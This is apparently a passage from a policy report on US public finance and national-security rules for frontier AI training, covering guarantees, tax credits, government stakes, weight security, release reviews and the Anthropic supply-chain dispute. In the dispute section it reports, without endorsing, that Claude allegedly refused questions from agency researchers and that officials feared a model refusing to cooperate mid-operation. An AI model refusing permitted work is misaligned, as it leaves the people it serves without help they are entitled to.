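|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | Taxpayers, usually on delivery | The developer | The developer | Moves |
| Grant | Taxpayers, in advance | Taxpayers, up to the amount of the grant | The developer | Moves |
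| Public supercomputer | Taxpayers, sometimes with companies | Whoever owns the machine | Its users | Moves |
| Government loan | Taxpayers | The owners first, then taxpayers | The owners | Moves |
| Guarantee | Private lenders | The owners first, then taxpayers | The owners, who pay less interest | Moves, with the risk |
| Tax credit | The owner, with a refund from taxpayers | Both, since the refund is already paid | The owner | Moves |
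| Federal land and power | The developer | The developer, and perhaps electricity customers | The developer | Can fall |
| Purchase of shares | Taxpayers | All shareholders, including taxpayers | All shareholders, including taxpayers | Moves |
| Priority order | The buyer with priority | That buyer, while other buyers bear the delay | That buyer | Moves |

### Purchase contracts

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In the third quarter of 2026, $200 million would have paid for less than two days of Anthropic's compute. The government still wants to buy more AI, despite the department's later dispute with Anthropic. *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Trump signed a directive in June 2026 on supplying the most advanced systems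 to the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

These contracts pay for the use of models, so they help finance training just as any other customer's payments do. The developer keeps the model and can sell it to others.

A promise to buy for many years, as in the US-China commission's proposal, would help a developer more, because the developer could borrow against the expected income. Who bore the risk would depend on the conditions. If the government paid only for models that passed an agreed test, the developer would lose its investment when a model failed. If the government had to pay regardless, the contract would protect lenders much as a guarantee would.

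### Grants and public supercomputers

The Department of Energy runs the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data for use with AI. AI developers have pledged $2.4 billion of compute to the mission, so part of the support goes from companies to the government.

The department has also shared the cost of new machines. In October 2025 it announced a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD for two supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The department hosts the machines, the companies provide the capital and equipment, and both sides use the computing time. The same month, it announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. If each chip is equivalent to two or three H100s, Solstice would have less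 than a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

A public supercomputer widens access because the government can give time on it to university researchers who could not pay for a cluster. Public ownership doesn't make the chips much cheaper. The government avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin, but it bears the loss when newer chips make the machine obsolete.

With an ordinary grant, taxpayers lose their money if the project fails and have no claim on the profits if it succeeds. The Commerce Department now asks for shares in return for some grants. In May 2026 it agreed to give nine quantum computing companies $2.013 billion on these terms, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026).

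### The dispute over a federal backstop for OpenAI

On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said a federal "backstop" could help finance data centres. She described a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen" (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). She withdrew the remark the same day, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments.

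David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, responded the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed (Dataconomy, 2025). Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. On 7 November officials told Bloomberg that the administration had no plans to consider a backstop (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

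The dispute continued because OpenAI had asked the White House for other support in a letter of 27 October. Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the White House that OpenAI wanted loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act that could prop up its data centre investments. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025) described a narrower request, with grants, loans or guarantees for American manufacturers of transformers, cables and other grid equipment, and a tax credit for data centres. By this account, Altman's denial was accurate, though OpenAI would have benefited indirectly from getting electrical equipment sooner and at lower prices.

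Federal loans already support electricity for AI indirectly. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's power for 20 years. Taxpayers could lose money if Constellation doesn't repay the loan, but they have no direct exposure to any AI model.

### What a $30 billion guarantee would cost

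Suppose the government guaranteed $30 billion of a developer's debt and the interest rate fell by 2.75 percentage points. This is the gap between the loans with and without a private backstop in Anthropic's first chip deal, which is the most that the backstop could have been worth. The borrower would save:

$30 billion × 0.0275 = $825 million a year

In return, taxpayers would take on this cost:

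Expected yearly loss = debt × yearly probability of default × share of the debt that lenders cannot recover

The guarantee costs the public more than it saves the borrower once the yearly probability of default exceeds 2.75 per cent divided by the share of the debt lost in a default. That threshold would be 2.75 per cent a year if a default wiped out the whole debt, and 5.5 per cent if selling the chips recovered half of it.

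| Share of debt lost in a default | Payment by taxpayers | Break-even probability per year | Equivalent probability over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $30 billion | 2.75% | 13% |
| 75% | $22.5 billion | 3.7% | 17% |
| 50% | $15 billion | 5.5% | 25% |
| 25% | $7.5 billion | 11% | 44% |

The table shows the payments when the full $30 billion is still outstanding. If the borrower repaid the debt gradually, its saving and the taxpayers' exposure would fall by the same proportion, so the break-even probabilities would not change.

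Companies rated one step below investment grade, as Anthropic was in June 2026, have historically defaulted at well under 1 per cent a year. At a default rate of 1 per cent, with half the debt recovered, the guarantee would cost taxpayers an average of $150 million a year, much less than the borrower would save. But these averages cover many industries and may be a poor guide to companies that have committed to spend far more than they earn.

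OpenAI would probably be a riskier borrower than Anthropic. It had about $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Investors had committed $122 billion in March, so these losses did not mean default was close. But OpenAI has since had to cut the target for its latest funding round from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

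Average losses also understate the risk taxpayers take on. Lenders charge extra for the risk that a default will come during a crash, when their other investments are also losing value. A crash in AI would likewise reduce tax revenue just as the government had to cover defaults. US budget rules for federal credit mostly leave out the price of this risk, but the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses the budget for Congress, also produces "fair-value" estimates that include it.

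If private lenders priced the risk correctly, the fair-value cost of the guarantee would be about $825 million a year, the same amount the borrower saved, so the public would gain nothing overall. A guarantee would bring a net benefit if lenders were charging too much, perhaps because few of them know how to value used AI chips, or because rules stop many pension funds and insurers from buying junk bonds.

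The government could charge a fee to cover its risk. A fee of 1.5 percentage points would bring in $450 million a year and still save the borrower $375 million. If the government recovered half the debt after a default, the fee would cover average losses up to a default rate of 3 per cent a year.

A programme large enough to cover the industry would put far more taxpayer money at risk. Guaranteeing loans for the roughly $690 billion of chips for 20 gigawatts would save borrowers about $19 billion a year at the same interest gap. If all the borrowers defaulted and selling the chips recovered half the debt, taxpayers would owe the remaining $345 billion.

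### Tax relief

In an October 2025 letter, OpenAI asked the White House to work with Congress to widen the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit to cover AI data centres, servers and grid equipment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). The credit returns 35 per cent of the cost of a chip factory. At the time, it applied only to projects on which construction began before 2027, so Congress would also have had to extend it to cover later projects.

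Business Day (2025) reported that Altman called the tax credit "super different" from loan guarantees to OpenAI. Any company that builds can claim the credit, so officials do not have to choose which companies to support. But taxpayers would pay for the credit whether the project succeeded or failed, while a guarantee costs them only after a default.

The tax credit that OpenAI openly asked for could cost the government more than the debt guarantee it disowned. If a typical one-gigawatt data centre qualified in full, its owner would receive 35 per cent of $38 billion, or $13.3 billion. Guaranteeing $30 billion of debt for the same site would cost about $4.1 billion over five years at the break-even risk. The guarantee would cost as much as the credit only if the expected loss reached 44 per cent of the debt.

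The credit's cost would also be hard to limit. If half of the hyperscalers' projected 2026 capital spending had qualified, the credit would have cost the Treasury about $135 billion that year.

OpenAI argued that a wider tax credit would lower the cost of capital and attract private investment, according to Latitude Media. But the credit would do less to increase computing power while chips and electrical equipment are scarce. If factories can't produce more, buyers with the credit bid up prices, and part of the public money becomes profit for suppliers. The case is stronger for giving a credit to the factories, where new investment could relieve the shortage.

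The Bloomberg Government opinion article *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* objected that taxpayers would pay for speculative projects that mainly served a private company. It called on Congress to make any support conditional on measurable public benefits. Such conditions could recover part of the cost, for example through computing time for universities, but would also make the credit worth less to companies.

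### Federal land and electricity

In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Private companies would build and finance the projects. The government would provide the land and could help with permits.

Cheap land makes little difference to a data centre that costs $38 billion, but getting electricity to it sooner can be valuable. Epoch AI's figures put the cost of a one-gigawatt site's equipment and buildings at about $7.6 billion a year, excluding running costs. Each month that a finished site sits idle waiting for electricity therefore costs its owner roughly $630 million. A government that shortened the wait would lower the resource cost of computing without spending much.

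The Trump administration prefers this kind of help. When Sacks ruled out a bailout, he said the government wanted to make permitting and power generation easier. OpenAI (2025) made the same case in its letter, noting that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51.

The developer usually bears the loss if its model fails, but the public can end up paying part of it through electricity bills. A utility may build power plants and lines to serve a data centre for decades. If the data centre closes after a few years and its contract does not require the owner to pay the remaining cost, the utility may recover it from other customers.

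### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders first and pay for new industrial capacity through purchases, loans, guarantees and grants. The government invoked it more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic, according to Berg and Ho.

Under a priority order, the buyer still pays the supplier, but customers whose deliveries are late bear most of the cost of the delay, because the act protects the supplier from their claims. Suppose a state-led project takes the transformers that another developer ordered for a one-gigawatt site, and that site opens three months late. If the chips are already installed, the other developer loses about $1.9 billion worth of their use. A state-led site of the same size that opened three months earlier would gain about as much. The order would lower the total cost only if the state-led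 project made better use of those three months than the other developer would have.

The government could lower costs in the long run by financing new factories to end a shortage. Taxpayers would bear part of the loss if demand fell before the factories recovered their cost.

Berg and Ho also thought the act would let the government take over the output of nearby power plants. The original 1950 law allowed the government to requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. The current act lets the government direct how companies allocate scarce goods, including some energy supplies, so fully taking over power plants would probably require another law.

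### The government's stake in Intel and other companies

In August 2025 the government agreed to take 433.3 million shares in Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion of funding that it had awarded the company but not yet paid, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. The shares, priced at about $20.50 each, gave it 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker but no seat on the board.

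The conversion gave taxpayers a share of any gain in return for money the government had already promised Intel as a subsidy. If Intel fails, taxpayers lose about as much as they would have with a grant. Intel's other shareholders paid for the change, because they now own a smaller part of the company.

The second Trump administration has taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* put the money committed at about $10 billion, most of it for Intel, but that figure comes from a February 2026 study and may leave out later deals. Cato's Tad DeHaven said the administration had built the portfolio without approval from Congress, whereas Congress authorized the 2008 bank rescue.

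Trump may next seek a government stake in Nvidia. In November 2026 he said it was "probably not too late" to take one, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). At the start of December officials told the news site Semafor that he was serious, though he had not raised the idea with the company. Nvidia already makes large profits, so buying its shares would not finance any developer's training. It would give the Treasury part of the profit Nvidia makes when developers buy its chips.

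### The 2026 talks on stakes in AI companies

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and other companies that use AI, and could pay the returns to households. In early June, Trump confirmed that his officials were looking at ways to give the public a stake in AI companies. White House officials had discussed the idea with Altman for more than a year, according to Deutscher, and OpenAI would donate the shares.

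Officials disagreed about where any shares should go, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state.

At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, Altman's suggested 5 per cent stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each American. A fund that held the stake and paid out 5 per cent of its value a year would give each person about $9 a year. If OpenAI donated the stake, taxpayers would pay nothing for it and the company would receive no money for training.

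A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. Around the start of October, Trump answered "I might" when TIME asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The government holdings CBS News described at the start of December included neither company.

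### Senator Sanders's 50 per cent tax

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants a much larger public share. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make each large AI company issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of the company's equity. The fund would pay nothing for the shares.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. GPT-4's estimated compute is above this threshold and DeepSeek V3's is below it. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI business, and the tax would apply only to that part.

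Sanders estimates that the fund would hold almost $7 trillion. When he introduced the bill, half of OpenAI and Anthropic together was worth about $0.9 trillion at the valuations then available, so most of the fund would have to come from other companies. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) says these would include Nvidia, Tesla and Dell. It also predicts that the bill would lower the valuations his estimate is based on.

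The tax would make it more expensive to finance training by selling shares, because the fund would receive one free share for every share the company issued later. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has already given the fund half of its shares. It then raises $50 billion from new investors, which makes it worth $1.05 trillion:

| Owner | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund | $500 billion | $525 billion |
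| Existing private shareholders | $500 billion | $475 billion |
| New investors | | $50 billion |

The fund would gain value equal to half of the money raised, at the expense of existing private shareholders. These shareholders would break even only if spending the $50 billion added $100 billion to the company's value. The rule would therefore discourage investment and push companies towards borrowing, which would make default more likely.

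Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year on direct payments and public services. If the fund were worth $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 per person. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares for these payments, so the cash might have to come from dividends. OpenAI and Anthropic both made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026 and are unlikely to pay dividends soon, although a company such as Nvidia could.

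Senator Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. Taxpayers would have invested no money, so they would have none to lose. But the fund would shrink, and people who relied on its payments would receive less.

Sanders introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026 as S. 4825. The news agency AFP judged at the time that it had virtually no chance of passing. It will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders could reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, but it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump said in June that his voters' economic views and Sanders's "aren't that far apart", though he has not endorsed a 50 per cent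 tax.

### Bailouts

Warren fears that OpenAI is tying itself so closely to the government and the wider economy that the government would have to rescue it. In her November 2025 letter to the White House, she accepted tax credits and loan guarantees as useful tools but objected to letting investors keep the gains while taxpayers bore the losses. She also asked OpenAI when it would seek or accept government support.

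Sacks's reply that other developers would take a failed company's place addresses the supply of AI models. Albergotti similarly argued in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (2025) that failure is normal in Silicon Valley and that technology companies are not like banks. Neither argument fully resolves the concern about lenders. Broadcom could have up to $114 billion at risk on Anthropic alone, and investors have lent tens of billions of dollars against chips and buildings. A government might let a developer fail and still come under pressure to protect the companies that financed it.

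*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) proposed agreeing on the terms of government support in advance. AI companies would get no automatic rescue, and governments that supported them would receive either part of the companies' revenue or warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Warrants would give taxpayers some of the gain in return for their risk. A promise not to rescue anyone is harder to keep, because a later government can change its mind in a crisis. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund to save a failing company, but Congress could still vote other money for a rescue.

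### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owns part of a company has a financial reason to regulate it gently and to buy its products. DeHaven compared such a government to a referee with a stake in the teams. A government stake in Nvidia would create a further conflict because Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars of its shares. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments independently.

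Kalash proposes a separate public fund with little or no voting power, run by people who do not regulate or buy AI. Norway's sovereign wealth fund limits itself to 10 per cent of any listed company. Such limits would reduce the conflict, but they would also reduce the public's influence, which is one of Sanders's main aims. His fund would vote its shares and appoint directors, who could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. It would also own half of each of several competing companies, although the bill bars it from coordinating how they compete.

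Supporters of a small passive government stake would accept less influence in exchange for a share of the gains. Kalash also thinks a stake could improve the companies' public standing, but he warns that they might use it to gain political protection. A stake too small to influence a company could still be worth enough to make officials reluctant to fine the company or break it up.

### Foreign customers' distrust

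The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, warned in June 2026 that no one would trust an American AI company partly owned by the US government, and compared this to American distrust of the Chinese company Huawei. Simon Koser, a co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told Buntz that some European companies and governments might prefer the French developer Mistral as AI became a matter of national security. Koser spoke before Trump's remarks about ownership, so the government's growing role in AI could drive customers away even without a public stake.

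Foreign customers already depend on companies that must obey US law, and a passive fund with no access to company data would give the US government little new power over them. State-backed investors such as MGX already own shares in OpenAI, and the company has kept growing. These points weaken Marcus's prediction, but customers might still see a US government stake differently from one held by a small foreign state.

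Even a modest loss of trust could outweigh the savings from cheaper capital. If Anthropic still kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its models, losing about 1.4 per cent of revenue at its third-quarter sales rate would cost it $825 million a year, as much as the guarantee in the example would save.

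## How security rules would change who may train

A government can also use national security rules to change who trains frontier models, without spending money itself. It can require developers to guard their models, vet their staff or wait for a review. It can restrict who buys chips and bar a company from government work. As of early December 2026, the US government requires no licence to train a model, and most of its security measures for AI developers are voluntary. The main exceptions are export controls on chips and the power to exclude suppliers.

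| Measure | US position in early December 2026 | Who would bear most of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | No required federal standard, voluntary help from agencies | Small and open-weight developers |
| Staff vetting | Voluntary help from agencies | Developers with many foreign researchers |
| Review before release | Voluntary, up to 30 days | Developers at the frontier |
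| Testing or limits during training | Proposed in California | Developers at the frontier |
| Chip export controls | In force, but looser than before | Chinese developers |
| Exclusion from government supply chains | In force against Anthropic | Any developer that limits military use |
| Chips reserved for chosen developers | No rule | Everyone not chosen |

### Protecting model weights

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US military, defined five security levels for a model's weights (its parameters). Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a developer could probably keep out.

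| Security level | Strongest attacker | Attacker's budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional making a moderate effort | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's agency on a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's agency on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

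To reach the higher levels, a developer has to change how its researchers work. It must keep the weights on a few closely guarded machines, let fewer people access the weights, and limit how fast data can leave the building, so that copying out a file that large would take too long. Level 5 also requires completely isolated networks. Nevo and colleagues thought that no developer could reach level 5 at the time, and that getting there would take years and government help.

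No federal rule requires any of these levels. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to partner with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the companies' models, including from distillation. The agencies can share intelligence, stage test attacks and help secure data centres. Since January 2026, California has required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it lets them choose how strict those protections are.

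In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin suggests that Congress could go further and make companies fix the security of their model weights before they train more powerful models. He thinks such a law has enough support in both parties to survive a veto, and considers it "entirely possible" that China is already stealing weights.

There appears to be no published estimate of what level 4 or 5 would cost a frontier developer, so the table compares two hypothetical costs with budgets from earlier sections. Anthropic's budget includes inference, while the others cover only R&D compute.

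| Developer and period | Compute budget for a year | Security at $1 billion a year | Security at $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026 | about $40 billion | 2.5% of budget | 0.25% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 20% | 2% |
| Z.ai, July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 463% | 46% |
| MiniMax, October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 709% | 71% |

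A fixed cost of $1 billion would equal nine days of Anthropic's compute spending, but more than four times Z.ai's whole R&D compute budget. It would do more to keep small developers out than the price of a training run, which they can reduce by copying methods others have already found.

The real gap would probably be smaller, because security costs are not entirely fixed. A small developer has fewer people and buildings to guard, and its models may not be worth a top-priority spying operation. A cloud company could also build one secure site and rent it to several developers. Ten developers splitting a $1 billion bill equally would each pay $100 million, which is still almost half of Z.ai's R&D compute budget.

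Open-weight developers could not comply with a rule to protect model weights, however much they spent, because they publish the weights. If the government required this protection for every model above some level of ability, it would in effect ban open-weight models above that level.

### Vetting staff

Private developers mostly decide for themselves whom to hire. Under the June memorandum, agencies may help companies with "personnel vetting", but a company can decline the help.

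An arrest at OpenAI has strengthened the case for vetting. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, the FBI charged an OpenAI employee from Saudi Arabia in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States, but did not say a foreign state was behind it. The charge is unproven, and one case can't show whether excluding foreigners would prevent more theft than vetting everyone with access.

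Requiring formal security clearances would be far more restrictive, because the US government normally grants them only to citizens, and many of the best AI researchers are Chinese nationals. A large developer could keep uncleared staff on public products while cleared staff worked on the most sensitive models, but a start-up with twenty researchers might lose the person who designed its training method. Researchers who lost their jobs might also take what they know to a developer abroad.

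### Reviews before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the procedure:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
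3. The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together choose which partners get early access.

The order explicitly does not authorize a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models. Buntz reported that Trump had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May that included a 90-day review, but cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks objected that the delay would help China.

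A review that delayed release by 30 days would use up about a quarter of the leaders' four-month lead over open-weight models, and a 90-day delay would use up about three quarters. A developer can keep using the model internally during the review, so it loses sales more than research time. Followers lose nothing if their models are too weak to require review. The review therefore puts the leaders at a slight disadvantage, whereas the cost of protecting model weights favours them.

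Officials completed the framework for these reviews in August but did not plan to publish it. Semafor's *View* reports that officials discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic, and cites Politico's finding that the reviews would cover only top-tier American models. Secrecy could help keep attackers from learning which abilities the government tests for. But it also makes it hard for a newcomer to find out what a review would involve, while two of its largest competitors have already discussed the framework with officials.

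### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. The accord has no legal force. It lets each company choose its own evaluator and testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

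The six companies that signed the accord will meet regularly to write industry standards, which could later become law. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign. No university or small developer signed either. If the signatories base the standards on what they already do, compliance will cost them little and their future competitors much more.

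On 4 October, Trump established the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Clayton. It has 120 days to report, so its recommendations are due in February 2027. Clayton wants the public to see that the government is "the cop on the beat", and the group is considering whether to require developers to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

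According to Daws (2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*), Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, thinks self-regulation can work if the government and other interested groups take part (Council on Foreign Relations, *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*). The companies know their systems best, so they could write workable rules quickly. But membership could become a licence in practice if cloud companies, insurers or government buyers refused to deal with non-members.

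### California's proposals

California's proposals would affect training most directly. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations, which would require independent testing at every stage of training, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). State officials could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. They could also limit the use of AI to design new AI, which would affect Anthropic more than most companies because Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's code.

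Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch* (2026) reports two ideas that could help smaller developers. State officials might assign evaluators to companies, so that evaluators would no longer depend on large developers for their next contract. The state would also add a surcharge to evaluators' fees to fund CalCompute, a public cloud service. None of this is law, but California's legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December. Any limit on training would have to overcome opposition from some of the state's largest companies.

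### Who may buy chips

Since October 2022 American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule that divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and other rivals remained almost entirely shut out. The rule also restricted exports of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and later allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

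Export controls have probably done more than any other security measure to shape who can train frontier models. They are the main cause of China's shortage of computing power, according to the US-China commission, but they also give China a reason to develop its own chips. Wiblin thinks both parties in Congress would support tighter controls.

The administration would rather sell AI to allies than restrict their access to it. In July 2025 Trump ordered a national effort to export "full-stack" American AI packages, which combine chips, software and models (George Mason University, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320*, 2025). An ally that buys one gets modern AI sooner but has less reason to pay for training its own.

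No US rule reserves chips for particular developers, so the chips go mostly to the companies that can pay for them. In 2025 the Senate approved a measure to make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill. The June memorandum calls for a plan to give military and intelligence agencies enough computing power, including new high-security sites. Those agencies would compete with private developers for chips, but the plan would not give any developer priority over another. The government could do that through priority orders under the Defense Production Act.

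### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has tested how far the government can go against a private developer. It wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, but the company would not allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He issued the formal decision on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court.

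| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for Anthropic's public criticism? | Yes | No, it acted because negotiations had failed |
| Result | Anthropic won a permanent injunction | The exclusion stands, by two votes to one |

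In California, Judge Rita Lin called the government's action "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She left the department free to stop buying Claude, but blocked a wider campaign in which the government told other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and military contractors not to do unrelated business with it, according to Popular AI (2026) in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

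The appeals court considered whether Hegseth's view of the risk was reasonable, and deferred to the government on national security. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a planned operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a military operation.

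The judges also found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that this reasoning could extend to many other suppliers. Every AI company trains its own models and can usually update them, so in practice the government could use the power against any developer whose conditions it disliked.

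Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced the decision before finding reasons for it, and that the ruling would discourage developers from limiting dangerous uses of their models (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). A think tank aligned with Trump sided with the department. On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

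Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. No decision appears to have come by early December. The exclusion remains in force, and the department has told MeriTalk that it no longer uses Anthropic's products.

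The June memorandum applies similar demands to every military and intelligence supplier. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but can grant exceptions for up to a year.

None of this has stopped Anthropic from training. Its defence contract was worth at most $200 million, and the company raised more than $80 billion in November while under the exclusion. The campaign that Judge Lin blocked could have done much more damage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Defense Department, and Anthropic has contracts with them for at least $276 billion of computing. If they had been forced to choose between Anthropic and the department, Anthropic might have lost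 many of the chips it trains on. The government can therefore put the most pressure on a developer through the developer's suppliers, and the California ruling restricts that use of its power.

### Three possible arrangements

A government that wanted tighter control could regulate private developers, choose a few as contractors, or combine their work in one project. The table shows how each arrangement would probably affect those outside the leading companies.

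| | Private developers under security rules | A few favoured contractors | One pooled project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains frontier models | Any company that can meet the rules | Companies the government selects | One organisation |
| Start-ups | Can enter if they can pay for security | Supply the contractors or train smaller models | Train smaller models, or lose staff and chips to the project |
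| Universities | Study smaller models, perhaps on public machines | Do research for the contractors | Lend cleared researchers |
| Open-weight developers | Can publish below a set level of ability | Same, with less access to chips | Same, with the least access to chips |
| Allies | Buy chips and models | Buy what each contract permits | Depend on a political agreement |

Leaving training to private developers under security rules is the option closest to the present system, and it keeps the most competition. Five or more companies could keep trying different methods, and customers could switch from one company to another. Power would stay with the companies' executives, who might spend too little on security because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on the country rather than the company.

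At its best, this arrangement would require strict protection only for the most capable models. The government would let small developers rent secure sites and would assign independent evaluators, as California's panel suggests. But the largest companies would help set the threshold for strict protection, and could afford to push it down far enough to cover their smaller rivals.

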